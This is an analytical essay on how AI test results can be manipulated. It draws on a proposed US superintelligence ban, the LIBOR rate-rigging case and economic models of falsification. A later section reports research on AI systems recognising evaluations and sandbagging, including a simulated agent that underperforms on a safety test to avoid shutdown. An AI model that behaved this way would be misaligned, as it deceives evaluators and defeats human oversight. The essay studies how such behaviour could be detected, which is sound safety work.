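Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. The bill would attach much harsher consequences to a capability test. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with penalties that include prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty".

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks. This definition raises many of the questions that made OpenAI's AGI clause hard to apply. The second is a system that could devise and carry out a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power. No one can test that ability directly, so evaluators would have to infer it from simpler tasks.

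Small changes in wording could decide which models the ban covers. The sponsors' September 3 summary referred to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. Suppose a model beats people in 40 out of 100 domains and equals them in another 20. It would probably fit the summary's description, because it matches or exceeds people in 60 domains, but it would not fit a definition that required outperforming them in most domains.

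The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The EU uses the same threshold to impose extra duties. A false trigger does much more harm when it halts work than when it adds duties.

The most disputed part of the bill is a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and that the ban covers any system that displays even one. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. The table gives possible tests for five of the traits, based on descriptions in Reason and in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

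| Trait | Possible test | What the tester would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Compare the pace of research with and without the model | How much faster counts as "greatly" |
| Getting round restrictions to hack computers | Let the model attack a practice network | How well defended the network should be |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Compare people working with and without the model | How much help counts, and for whom |
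| Deceiving humans | Give the model tasks in which lying is useful | Whether lying on request counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Give the model access to its own software | Whether changing its memory or tools counts |

The answers largely determine whether existing models are covered. In Anthropic's trial, Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon, though by less than the company thought would add significant risk. The trial didn't test weapon design, but if any real improvement counts as help, a similar result in a design trial would make the model illegal.

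Testing for several traits also raises the chance of a false trigger. If each of six independent tests wrongly detected a trait in 5% of harmless models, about 26% of harmless models would fail at least one test. Requiring stronger evidence for each trait would reduce these errors but would let through a larger share of dangerous models.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. Its best evidence is that the sponsors, when announcing the bill, warned that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to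 research. It is debatable whether a doubling meets the bill's requirement of "greatly" faster, but the bill also covers automating research, without that qualifier.

Sanders and Casar think such abilities are the reason to act. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar argued that no other industry sets safety limits by its own tolerance for risk, and said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

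Read literally, the list covers existing models, as the critics say. Casar's assurance is consistent with this, because many simpler systems would remain legal. The sponsors can coherently reply that the bill is meant to cover the most advanced current models. But developers who could face prison need to know what level of an ability is illegal, and the phrase "could lead to" gives them little guidance.

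Such severe penalties would also give developers a strong reason to get low test scores, or not to test at all. The bill counters this by punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a company that ignored obvious signs of a banned ability might not escape penalties by avoiding the test. The new department would also monitor advanced systems throughout their development, which would make it harder for a developer to be the only one testing its systems.

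The bill has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The September bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. A narrower ban would need a definition that evaluators could apply. Even with confidential data, METR and Anthropic were unsure that summer whether the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled.

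## LIBOR: a financial benchmark that was manipulated and replaced

There is still little evidence that people manipulate AI tests for money, but the manipulation of a financial benchmark, the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), is well documented. LIBOR was a set of daily interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. A company might have borrowed at "three-month LIBOR plus 0.2%". In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a variable rate, which was often LIBOR.

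HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion used the benchmark. Most of that money never changed hands, because the parties to a swap exchange only the interest. But an error of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) on $300 trillion comes to $30 billion a year. The banks whose estimates determined LIBOR also traded these contracts, so they had a financial stake in the rate they helped set.

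### From estimates to a published rate

Each bank on a LIBOR panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11:00 AM in London. A bank could submit an estimate without having borrowed anything that day. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body, ran LIBOR, and the data company Thomson Reuters calculated it. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), the UK financial regulator's findings on Barclays, the US dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011. Thomson Reuters discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight.

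Discarding outliers limits the effect of a false submission but doesn't remove it. Suppose the honest estimates of a smaller panel of eight banks run from 5.00% to 5.07% in steps of one basis point. The formula drops the two highest and two lowest submissions. The table shows what happens if the bank with an honest estimate of 5.05% submits something else.

| The bank submits | Submissions that count | Published rate |
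|---|---|---|
| 5.05% (honest) | 5.02, 5.03, 5.04, 5.05 | 5.035% |
| 5.02% | 5.02, 5.02, 5.03, 5.04 | 5.0275% |
| 4.00% | 5.01, 5.02, 5.03, 5.04 | 5.025% |

The formula excludes the absurd submission of 4.00% from the average, but the submission still lowers the rate by one basis point because it pushes another bank's low estimate into the average. Traders at Barclays understood this, and two of them told colleagues they hoped the formula would exclude the bank's submission.

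In March 2006, a Barclays trader emailed a request for a low three-month rate on a day when about $80 billion of the desk's contracts would reset. The employee who submitted the bank's rates replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. If the bank's submission was among the eight averaged at either rate, lowering it by one basis point lowered the average by an eighth of a basis point. Over three months, that was worth $250,000 on $80 billion of contracts ($80 billion × 0.0001 × ⅛ × ¼).

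### Trading profits and the appearance of health

Between January 2005 and May 2009, Barclays' submitters received at least 173 requests from traders about US dollar LIBOR. The Financial Services Authority compared 111 of these requests with what the bank then submitted. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% went against it and the rest were unclear. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of five to one, especially as submitters often wrote back to agree. One submitter admitted moving rates by a basis point or two, while another denied taking the requests into account.

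Barclays traders also asked other banks for help, and 56 of their 63 requests to outsiders concerned EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. This may be because one bank could move EURIBOR much less than it could move dollar LIBOR. At least 40 banks contributed to EURIBOR, and the formula dropped the highest and lowest 15% of submissions, so at least 28 counted towards the average. After one coordinated attempt in 2007, a trader explained that "the trick is you must not do this alone". The larger panel didn't stop banks from manipulating the rate as a group.

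The second motive was reputation. The BBA published every bank's submissions daily, and during the financial crisis a high submission suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to the bank that made it. Barclays' submissions were among the highest, and in September 2007 Bloomberg published an article asking what was wrong with the bank. Managers then told submitters to keep their submissions closer to those of other banks, a practice that the Financial Services Authority called "lowballing". On November 29, Barclays saw offers in the market at 5.60%. Its submitter wanted to submit 5.50%, but managers overruled him and the bank submitted 5.30%.

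Trimming does not discourage lowballing, because a bank's own submission improves its image even if the formula discards it. Trimming also cannot correct the rate if most of the panel lowballs. If every bank submitted a figure 20 basis points too low, the published rate would be 20 basis points too low, a difference of $5 million over three months on a $10 billion position. Lowballing always pushed the rate down, while traders' distortions could partly cancel out over time because traders wanted a higher rate on some days and a lower one on others.

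Barclays told the Financial Services Authority, the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the BBA that other banks' submissions looked too low, though it was less candid about its own. The Wall Street Journal questioned LIBOR's accuracy in April 2008. The BBA reviewed the process that summer and kept it. Banks on the panels also helped oversee LIBOR through a committee whose membership was not public, so the people best placed to object had a conflict of interest.

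### Fines and overturned convictions

Barclays settled in June 2012, paying £59.5 million in the UK. Its American penalties were $200 million to the CFTC and $160 million to the Justice Department (CFTC, 2012). By February 2013, British and American regulators had fined three banks a total of more than $2.6 billion, according to *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators.

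Criminal cases against individuals were less successful. A jury convicted Tom Hayes, a trader, of conspiracy to defraud over LIBOR in 2015, and another convicted Carlo Palombo over EURIBOR in 2019. Hayes received 14 years in prison, later cut to 11, and Palombo received four. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

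The UK Supreme Court reasoned that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion and that a submitter often had to choose from a range of defensible figures. A submission was false only if it did not reflect the submitter's real opinion. Hayes admitted asking for figures that suited his trades but said he wanted them to stay within the honest range. His trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided, as a question of fact, whether such a submission was genuine. It did not find the men innocent, and said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

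Prosecutors did not seek a retrial, partly because both men had served their sentences. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025), which has since been updated, records that the Court of Appeal overturned five more convictions on October 7, 2026. Two days later, the court overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. Only one of the nine convictions from the investigation remains.

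The regulator's case for fining Barclays was much easier to make than a prosecution that has to show an opinion was insincere. The regulator treated it as misconduct for submitters to consider traders' positions at all, and emails could prove that they had. Similarly, when an AI company's threshold depends on what its experts believe, a rule that keeps people with a stake in the answer away from the experts is easier to enforce than a rule against insincere answers.

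### Reforming the benchmark

The British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, to review LIBOR after the Barclays settlement. He recommended reforming it rather than replacing it, because a rushed replacement could have destabilised markets and led to lawsuits over existing contracts. Under his ten-point plan, submitting rates and running LIBOR would become regulated activities, and the BBA would no longer run LIBOR. Banks would have to support their submissions with records of real transactions, and rates supported by too few transactions would end. The government accepted the recommendations in full.

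Wheatley also proposed publishing each bank's submissions only after three months. The delay weakens a bank's motive to submit falsely low rates, since old figures are a poor guide to its current health, but it doesn't reduce the motive to manipulate submissions for trading profits. It also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a suspicious submission on the day it is made.

The HM Treasury review rejected several other formulas. A median is less sensitive to outliers, but gives more influence to a bank near the middle. In the eight-bank example, changing 5.05% to 5.02% moves the median by one basis point and the trimmed average by three-quarters of a basis point. Another option was to pick one of the middle submissions at random. According to the review, this would make manipulation unlikely to succeed, because no bank could know whether its figure would count. But a random pick has the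 same expected value as the trimmed average, so a trader who manipulated the rate often would gain just as much in the long run.

In 2013, IOSCO published 19 principles for financial benchmarks in general, in four groups.

| Group | Some of the requirements | Weakness in LIBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | One body takes responsibility; its staff's pay doesn't depend on the benchmark's level | Panel banks helped oversee their own submissions |
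| Quality of the benchmark | Real transactions in an active market anchor it; someone checks regularly that the market still works | Banks rarely made some of the loans that LIBOR described |
| Quality of the method | The method is public; users get notice of changes; plans exist for the benchmark's end | Many contracts had no workable replacement rate |
| Accountability | Auditors check compliance; the administrator keeps records for five years and handles complaints | Barclays had no specific controls on submissions until December 2009 |

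The principles generally put completed transactions first among the evidence a benchmark can use, then firm offers to buy or sell, and expert judgement last. An administrator may depart from that order on a day with few trades, but only if an active market exists. The principles are recommendations, and IOSCO expects administrators to explain each year how far they comply.

### Replacing LIBOR in existing contracts

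The only requirement that reform could not satisfy was an active market. Banks had largely stopped making unsecured loans to one another with terms of several months, and better supervision could not create transactions to measure. In 2017 the UK regulator announced that after 2021 it would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit rates.

The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans backed by US government debt. These loans typically exceed $1 trillion a day. Someone who wants to move SOFR has to lend or borrow huge sums at bad rates, whereas a trader could move LIBOR by asking a colleague to change the rate their bank submitted.

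SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, because it covers one night instead of three months and is based on loans made safer by collateral. Putting SOFR into old contracts without an adjustment would have taken money from everyone who was due to receive LIBOR. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the standard contracts for swaps, therefore added a fixed margin to SOFR equal to the median gap between the two rates over five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the margin was about 0.26 percentage points, or about $6.5 million every three months on a $10 billion contract.

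The fallback in ISDA's older contracts was to ask several banks for quotes. That could work for a day when LIBOR was not published, but not after it ended permanently, because banks would have little reason to keep answering. In October 2020 ISDA published a protocol that companies could sign once to add a new fallback to their old contracts with every other signatory. The new fallback also applied if the regulator found that LIBOR no longer represented its market, even if it was still being published.

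The protocol could not fix every contract. Changing the interest on a bond, for instance, may require every holder's consent. Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022 for contracts under US law that had no workable fallback. When the main dollar rates ended in mid-2023, the Act replaced LIBOR in those contracts with a rate based on SOFR, plus the same kind of margin. It overrode clauses that relied on polling banks, left alone those that named a clear replacement, and protected people from lawsuits for applying the new rate. The last LIBOR rates, by then calculated by formula without bank submissions, ended in 2024, though EURIBOR continues, as LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025) notes.

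### What carries over to AI tests

The most useful lessons concern people and records. The American settlement required Barclays to build barriers between traders and submitters, keep records of each submission and audit the process. An AI company could similarly separate staff whose pay depends on a launch from those who choose the prompts and count the attempts. Such rules don't depend on what is being measured, and neither does a fallback that the parties agree on before they know who will gain from it.

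LIBOR was repaired mainly by switching to actual transactions, and AI testing has no close equivalent. There is no heavily traded market whose prices show whether an AI can do a researcher's job. AI companies do sell their models, but sales measure demand rather than ability, which was also the problem with the profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted. Arena collects millions of votes, but someone who votes falsely loses almost nothing, whereas someone who makes a loan at a false price loses money.

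AI tests also become outdated much faster. ISDA could calculate a fair margin because LIBOR and SOFR had a reasonably stable relationship over five years, which two AI tests seldom have. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and results on a saturated test can't predict a model's score on a harder one. The parties would therefore need to run both tests on the same models before the old one saturates. Regulators also took twelve years from the first LIBOR fine to the last published rate, far longer than most AI benchmarks stay useful.

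An AI test is in one respect easier to check than a LIBOR submission. If the developer keeps the exact model and its settings, an auditor can run the test again, whereas nobody can now find out what Barclays would have paid for a loan on a particular morning in March 2006.

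## How the stakes change the incentive to manipulate

Traders at LIBOR's panel banks wanted a higher rate on some days and a lower one on others. In most of the AI cases, whoever can influence the result wants it to move in one direction.

| Case | Gains from a high result | Gains from a low result | Who measures | Who decides | Can a small change have a large effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on Arena's leaderboard | Traders who bet on the model | Traders who bet on its rivals | Arena, from visitors' votes | The exchange | Yes, one place can decide the whole payout |
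| ARC Prize, 85% award | Contestants | Nobody directly | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | Yes, one puzzle can decide it |
| Performance insurance | The insurer | The policyholder | Depends on the policy | The insurer, then a court | Yes, unless the policy pays per point lost |
| AGI clause, 2025 version | OpenAI | Microsoft | No published test | The expert panel | Yes, a finding ended the revenue share |
| EU compute threshold | Nobody directly | The provider | The provider | The European Commission | Yes, the extra duties start together |
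| Companies' safety policies | Nobody directly | The developer | Mainly the developer | The developer's leadership | Yes, though an alert threshold softens it |
| LIBOR | Whoever was due to receive it | Whoever was due to pay it, and banks that wanted to look healthy | The panel banks | The banks' trade body | No, interest moved in proportion |

Bets and prizes reward inflated scores. A trader can also profit by lowering a model's rank, but on a leaderboard that means raising a rival's. Safety thresholds reward low scores, because a developer whose model stays below them avoids the cost of safeguards. An insured company wants a high starting score when it buys the policy and a low one when it makes a claim.

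The direction of manipulation matters because many defences work only against inflated scores or only against deflated ones. Secret questions make it harder to prepare a model to score well, but they don't stop a developer from using poor prompts to lower its score. Counting a model's best attempt is a sensible precaution in a test of dangerous abilities, but in a contract it rewards luck. A benchmark designed only to prevent inflated scores may therefore be a poor safety threshold.

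A developer can have both motives at once, because it wants a coding model to look capable to customers and harmless to regulators. Its claims to the two audiences can conflict, as when OpenAI advertised models that work for hours or days while maintaining that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

Under the AGI clause, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so each had a reason to examine the other's evidence. Opposed interests like these make manipulation more likely to be discovered. Safety thresholds mostly lack this protection because the people a dangerous model might hurt, who would benefit from an accurate result, seldom see the tests and have no say in the decision.

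### How much can safely depend on a score

Manipulation pays when the expected gain, Δp × S, is greater than the manipulation cost plus the expected penalty, C + q × P. Dividing by Δp gives a limit on the stake:

S ≤ (C + q × P) / Δp

For example, a contract might pay if a model scores at least 50 on a test with a standard error of 3 points. Someone can add three points to the result for $20,000, with a 20% chance of detection and a $100,000 penalty, so the expected cost of manipulation, C + q × P, is $40,000. If the model's true score is 48, the three points raise its chance of reaching the threshold from 25% to 63%. Manipulation is then profitable on average if the stake is more than $40,000 / 0.378, or about $106,000.

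If the true score is 42, the same three points raise the chance only from 0.4% to 4.8%, and the limit is about $910,000. The parties don't know in advance how close the result will be, so they should use the lower limit.

S has to include everything the manipulator gains from the result. Suppose four exchanges each cap a trader's stake in this score at $30,000. Manipulating the score for one contract would bring in about $11,000 on average, less than the $40,000 it costs. But a single false score wins all four contracts, for an expected gain of about $45,000, so manipulation is profitable even though each exchange's cap is well below the limit.

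The manipulator bears the cost C only once, however many contracts use the figure. The penalty might not grow either, since an exchange that punishes fraud on its own market can't recover winnings made on another. If the contracts have different thresholds or deadlines, the expected gain is the sum of each stake times its own Δp. Several people can also combine their stakes and share the cost.

A benchmark's publisher can't work out this total, because nobody has to tell it when a private contract, an employee's bonus or an investment depends on the score. A developer's stake also includes the sales and publicity that a high score brings. Anyone who writes a contract on a public score should therefore keep the stake well below the calculated limit.

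The limit also falls as a test ages. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question becomes less useful for distinguishing leading AI models as developers learn to predict it and as the AI models become too capable for it. If leaked questions cut the manipulation cost in the example from $20,000 to $5,000, the limit falls from $106,000 to about $66,000. A contract that runs for several years should use the limit expected at the end of its term.

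Legislators can't cap the stake in this way, because it depends on what compliance costs the developer. Instead, they have to increase the expected penalty or make manipulation more expensive. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a developer facing a $20 million delay.

### Graduated consequences

Near a single threshold, a small change in the score can be worth the whole stake, whereas a graduated consequence grows with the score. Suppose the contract in the example is worth $200,000, nearly twice the limit. If it pays the full amount at a score of 50, three false points are worth about $76,000 on average to the developer whose model has a true score of 48. If the payment instead rises by $10,000 for each point between 40 and 60, the same three points are worth about $30,000. That is less than the $40,000 cost of manipulation, so manipulating the score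 is no longer profitable.

But the graduated payment makes cheating more attractive to developers whose models are far from the threshold. For a model with a true score of 42, three false points are worth about $9,000 under the single threshold and $26,000 under the graduated payment. If cheating cost $20,000 instead of $40,000, only the developer of the better model would have an incentive to cheat under the single threshold, while both developers would under the graduated payment.

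A graduated contract also pays $20,000 for a score of 42, even though the parties may regard that score as a failure. It gives them a reason to dispute every point, whereas with a single threshold at 50 they have little reason to dispute a score of 42 or 58.

Some consequences are hard to introduce in stages. For example, half the required security measures may give much less than half the protection against theft of a model's weights. Access is easier to phase in, because a developer can give a new model to a few vetted customers first and widen the release as it learns more.

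Even when consequences are graduated, a result can be worth manipulating if each step is valuable enough. Payments tied to LIBOR moved in exact proportion to the rate, but a change of an eighth of a basis point was worth $250,000 to one group of Barclays traders.

### What the formal models recommend

Economists were working on rules for falsifiable information long before AI benchmarks existed. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers two people who share a risk. One has a guaranteed income and is indifferent to risk. The other has an uncertain income, wants insurance, and can falsify that income at a cost.

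Full insurance would require the second person to hand over every extra dollar earned in a good year, which is a strong reason to hide it. The best contract that prevents falsification therefore leaves that person with part of the risk. The required payment is the same across a range of low incomes, and above that range it rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar earned. If hiding a dollar costs 40 cents, for example, hiding it is profitable when the contract takes 50 cents of that dollar but not when it takes 30.

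The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's owner who loses $20,000 for each percentage point that accuracy falls. If the owner can lower the measured accuracy by a point for $5,000, manipulation is profitable whenever the insurance policy pays more than $5,000 a point. Removing that incentive would limit the policy to covering at most a quarter of the loss.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies decisions based on a score, such as loans based on credit ratings. Each applicant has a natural score, which is what the decision-maker wants to know, and a separate ability to inflate it. Applicants inflate their scores more when the decision depends more heavily on the score. This makes scores less informative because some applicants inflate more than others, so a high score may reflect either a high natural score or skill at gaming. If everyone inflated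 equally, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from each score.

A naive decision-maker gives the score a weight of 1, so each extra point raises the applicant's reward by one unit. Once applicants respond, the data might justify a weight of only 0.7, and a decision-maker who keeps adjusting will settle there. Frankel and Kartik prove that an even lower weight, perhaps 0.6, gives more accurate decisions.

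For example, suppose that in the model natural scores have a variance of 1, the ability to inflate them has a variance of 0.87, and the two are unrelated. The average squared error is then 0.87 when the score gets a weight of 1, 0.30 with a weight of 0.7 and 0.27 with a weight of 0.6. Ignoring the score gives an error of 1, so the naive rule, which uses a weight of 1, is only slightly better than having no test.

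The lower weight works only if the decision-maker sticks to it. When applicants inflate their scores less, the scores become more reliable, which tempts the decision-maker to rely on them more. A regulator could avoid this by writing the weight into a rule. But in a competitive market, a buyer who gives a score too little weight falls behind those who use it fully, so customers choosing AI models from a leaderboard can't easily keep to a lower weight on their own. The theoretical model also assumes that gaming produces nothing useful, but preparing for an AI test sometimes improves the system.

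Most AI triggers are closer to a yes-or-no decision, which *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) examines. In its model, the applicant always wants approval and can secretly falsify the test's inputs, at a cost that rises with the size of the change. The designer knows these costs and commits to a test in advance. The best test sets the pass mark above the real standard.

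*Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, has an example that can be put in dollars. Suppose approval is worth $100,000 and each false point costs $20,000. Three models have true scores of 3 points below the standard, 1 point above it and 3 points above it. If the pass mark is 1 point above the standard, the worst model's developer can pass by adding four false points for $80,000, a net gain of $20,000. If the pass mark is 3 points above the standard, that developer would need six false points, which cost $120,000, more than approval is worth, so it doesn't cheat. The middle model's developer still passes by adding two false points for $40,000.

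The stricter test therefore approves exactly the right models, but only if the developer of an acceptable model cheats. This would be an awkward basis for a law, since an honest developer with an acceptable model would fail. The earlier version also derives the best test that gives nobody a reason to falsify.

In a safety test the developer wants a low score, so the equivalent of raising the pass mark is setting the threshold below the level considered dangerous. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds this way, though their stated purpose is to deal with uncertainty rather than cheating.

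A stricter pass mark is not enough when falsification is cheap. If applicants are either good or bad, the gap between their chances of approval (Δp) can't exceed the cost of falsification divided by the value of approval (S). This is the stake limit without a penalty, solved for Δp. If approval is worth $100,000 and cheating costs $30,000, the gap is at most 30 percentage points. If cheating is free and secret, the test provides no useful information. But Skreta and Perez-Richet show that if the decision-maker can observe the falsification, the best test gives at least half the benefit of knowing the truth, even when cheating is free.

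Manipulation remains a problem when tests are repeated. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and can change the test at any moment. A bad worker sees the test and can exert effort to imitate a good one. To deter this, the employer has to limit how intensively it tests.

These models are more useful for showing which way to adjust a rule than for calculating an exact weight or pass mark. The calculations depend on what cheating costs, and there are few estimates of this for AI tests outside the research on vote-rigging.

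### Hiding the questions

Keeping test questions secret is a common way to make scores harder to inflate. Dave and colleagues examined its effects in a simulation with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers. Language models played the developers, regulator and funders over 40 monthly rounds. The researchers compared runs in which all 13 benchmarks were public with runs in which all were private. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between developers' published scores and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best.

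Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of them and widened it on three, those for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. In the simulation, a private benchmark weights abilities slightly differently from the public version. The clinical benchmark mainly measured knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to general reasoning, where the simulated AI systems were stronger. Their scores rose, but customers were no more satisfied.

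This is weak evidence against secret questions, because the researchers built the difference in weights into the simulation. They offer the results as hypotheses to test, not as predictions about a real market. They varied only the secrecy of the benchmarks, not the size of the stakes, and left out companies' internal safety tests. Still, the result is a reason for anyone who relies on a private test to check that it measures the same mix of abilities as the public version.

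### When the tested system recognises the test

A product can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured two Volkswagen models on the road and found nitrogen oxide emissions many times the US limit. They published the results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015.

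Perez-Richet and Skreta note that carmakers do most US emissions testing at their own facilities, while the regulator audits the data and tests some vehicles itself. An independent laboratory that repeated the official test on a Volkswagen would have got the same misleading result. Road measurements exposed the problem because the software treated them as ordinary driving.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Its developer could then benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities without knowing that the score was false.

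Evidence is growing that models recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported in December that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

A model that recognises a test may behave no differently, so recognition alone does not show sandbagging. But a rate of 96% makes it hard to check whether the model behaves differently, because only about 20 of 500 test runs would show no suspicion, a small group to compare with the rest. The Institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so evaluators can learn less from what a model writes before it answers.

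In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on more than 1,000 scenarios meant to reveal behaviour such as deception and the gaming of evaluations. The prompts never mentioned a test. The researchers detected risky behaviour at rates from 14% to 73%, and the rates fell sharply between generations of models. They suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise evaluations and adapt to them. The newer models might also be safer, and the detection rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

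In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) calculated how a harmful system would behave if it understood the consequences of a test. They modelled the test as a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among actions with uncertain rewards. The simulated agent tries to collect points over 50 tasks, choosing one of five actions each time. Each action earns between 0 and 90 points, with more points for more dangerous outcomes. The most dangerous action averages 78 points and the safest 2.4. If the agent's total reaches a safety threshold, the evaluators shut it down and it loses everything. Otherwise they release it, and it can collect points freely for a further period.

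The agent does best by holding back during the test. With a threshold of 200 points, it soon takes mostly the safest action. With a threshold of 1,000, it takes about five to ten dangerous actions before becoming more cautious. Its stake is what it can collect after release, so it has more reason to hold back when the period after release is longer.

Dyer and colleagues also built a statistical test for sandbagging that uses only the scores. It compares how likely a series of scores would be if the agent were holding back with how likely it would be if the agent were incompetent and always took the safest action. For example, the most dangerous action is 75 times as likely as the safest to produce a score of 90.

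In simulations of 10,000 series of each kind, the statistical test separated them almost perfectly with a threshold of 500 points. With a threshold of 100 points, it was almost useless once the agent expected 100 free steps after release, because holding back then looked much like incompetence. A stricter threshold can deter a developer that has to pay for every false point. It doesn't deter a system that loses nothing by underperforming, and it may make the underperformance harder to detect.

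The statistical test also requires a model of the agent's goals and possible actions, which evaluators don't have for a real AI system. The researchers acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and change its behaviour.

They suggest that sandbagging would be easier to detect if the system had no information about how strict the threshold was or how long the system might operate after release. That would be difficult to arrange under current law, because California requires large developers to publish their thresholds. AI models learn from public text, so a model may have learned the threshold that applies to it.

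## What an audit has to establish

An auditor checking an AI test result has to rely mainly on records and whatever access the developer allows. Before the result triggers a payment or a duty, the auditor needs to answer five questions about it.

### Was the tested model the one deployed?

An auditor can identify a model by a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code calculated from the file that stores them. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If the auditor gets the same hash during the test and on the servers that customers use, the weights are the same.

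Two products with the same weights can still behave differently, so the auditor also needs a record of each product's standing instructions, filters, tools and settings, such as how long the model may reason. Arena asks developers only to confirm in writing that the listed and public versions are identical, which is much weaker evidence.

Nobody can inspect every server, so a developer could send most customers to a cheaper model. The auditor can check for this by asking the product test questions through an ordinary account, without revealing its identity. If the model scored 80% in the audit, its score on 200 such questions would typically vary by about three points by chance. A test of that size would usually expose a substitute that was ten points worse, but not one that was two points worse. Developers also update their products often, so the audit result should apply only until the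 hash or the settings change.

### Had the model seen the test questions?

The direct way to find out whether a model was trained on test questions is to search its training data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can hardly verify how far test data has leaked, because the training data of the leading closed models is proprietary. A developer could let the auditor run the search on the developer's computers without handing over the data. But a search for exact text would miss translated or reworded questions, as well as synthetic data from another model trained on the questions.

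New questions avoid most of this, as in the Konwinski Prize, provided experts write them after the auditor records the hash. The auditor can also compare the model's scores on old and new questions. A model that gets 85% on the old ones and 70% on equally hard new ones has probably seen the old ones or something close to them. To check that the two sets are equally hard, the auditor can test older models whose training ended before either set existed.

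A developer can still train a model on the same kind of question as the test without using the test questions themselves. Searching the training data can't settle whether that is cheating, because the answer depends on what the contract or law is meant to reward.

New questions are also expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue that the easy questions in a benchmark are the first to leak and the first to stop distinguishing between leading models. Only a small number of very hard questions remain useful, and few experts can write them. In their model, a private benchmark producer spends too little on such questions because most of the benefit goes to others. They recommend public funding and a protected pool of live questions. But even protected questions reach the developer if the model runs only on the developer's servers, as happens with ARC Prize's semi-private tasks.

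### Could the model have done better?

The auditor needs the prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and full transcripts. The software around a model can by itself make a large difference to its score, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. For a prize, setting the same budget for everyone in advance is enough. A test of dangerous abilities should match the effort of a determined attacker, so the auditor also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and permission to fine-tune it.

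An auditor can check a result by giving a second team the same model and the same amount of time. If that team raises the score from 40% to 55%, the first team had not found the model's limit. If it does not raise the score, the first result is more credible, but somebody may still find a better method later.

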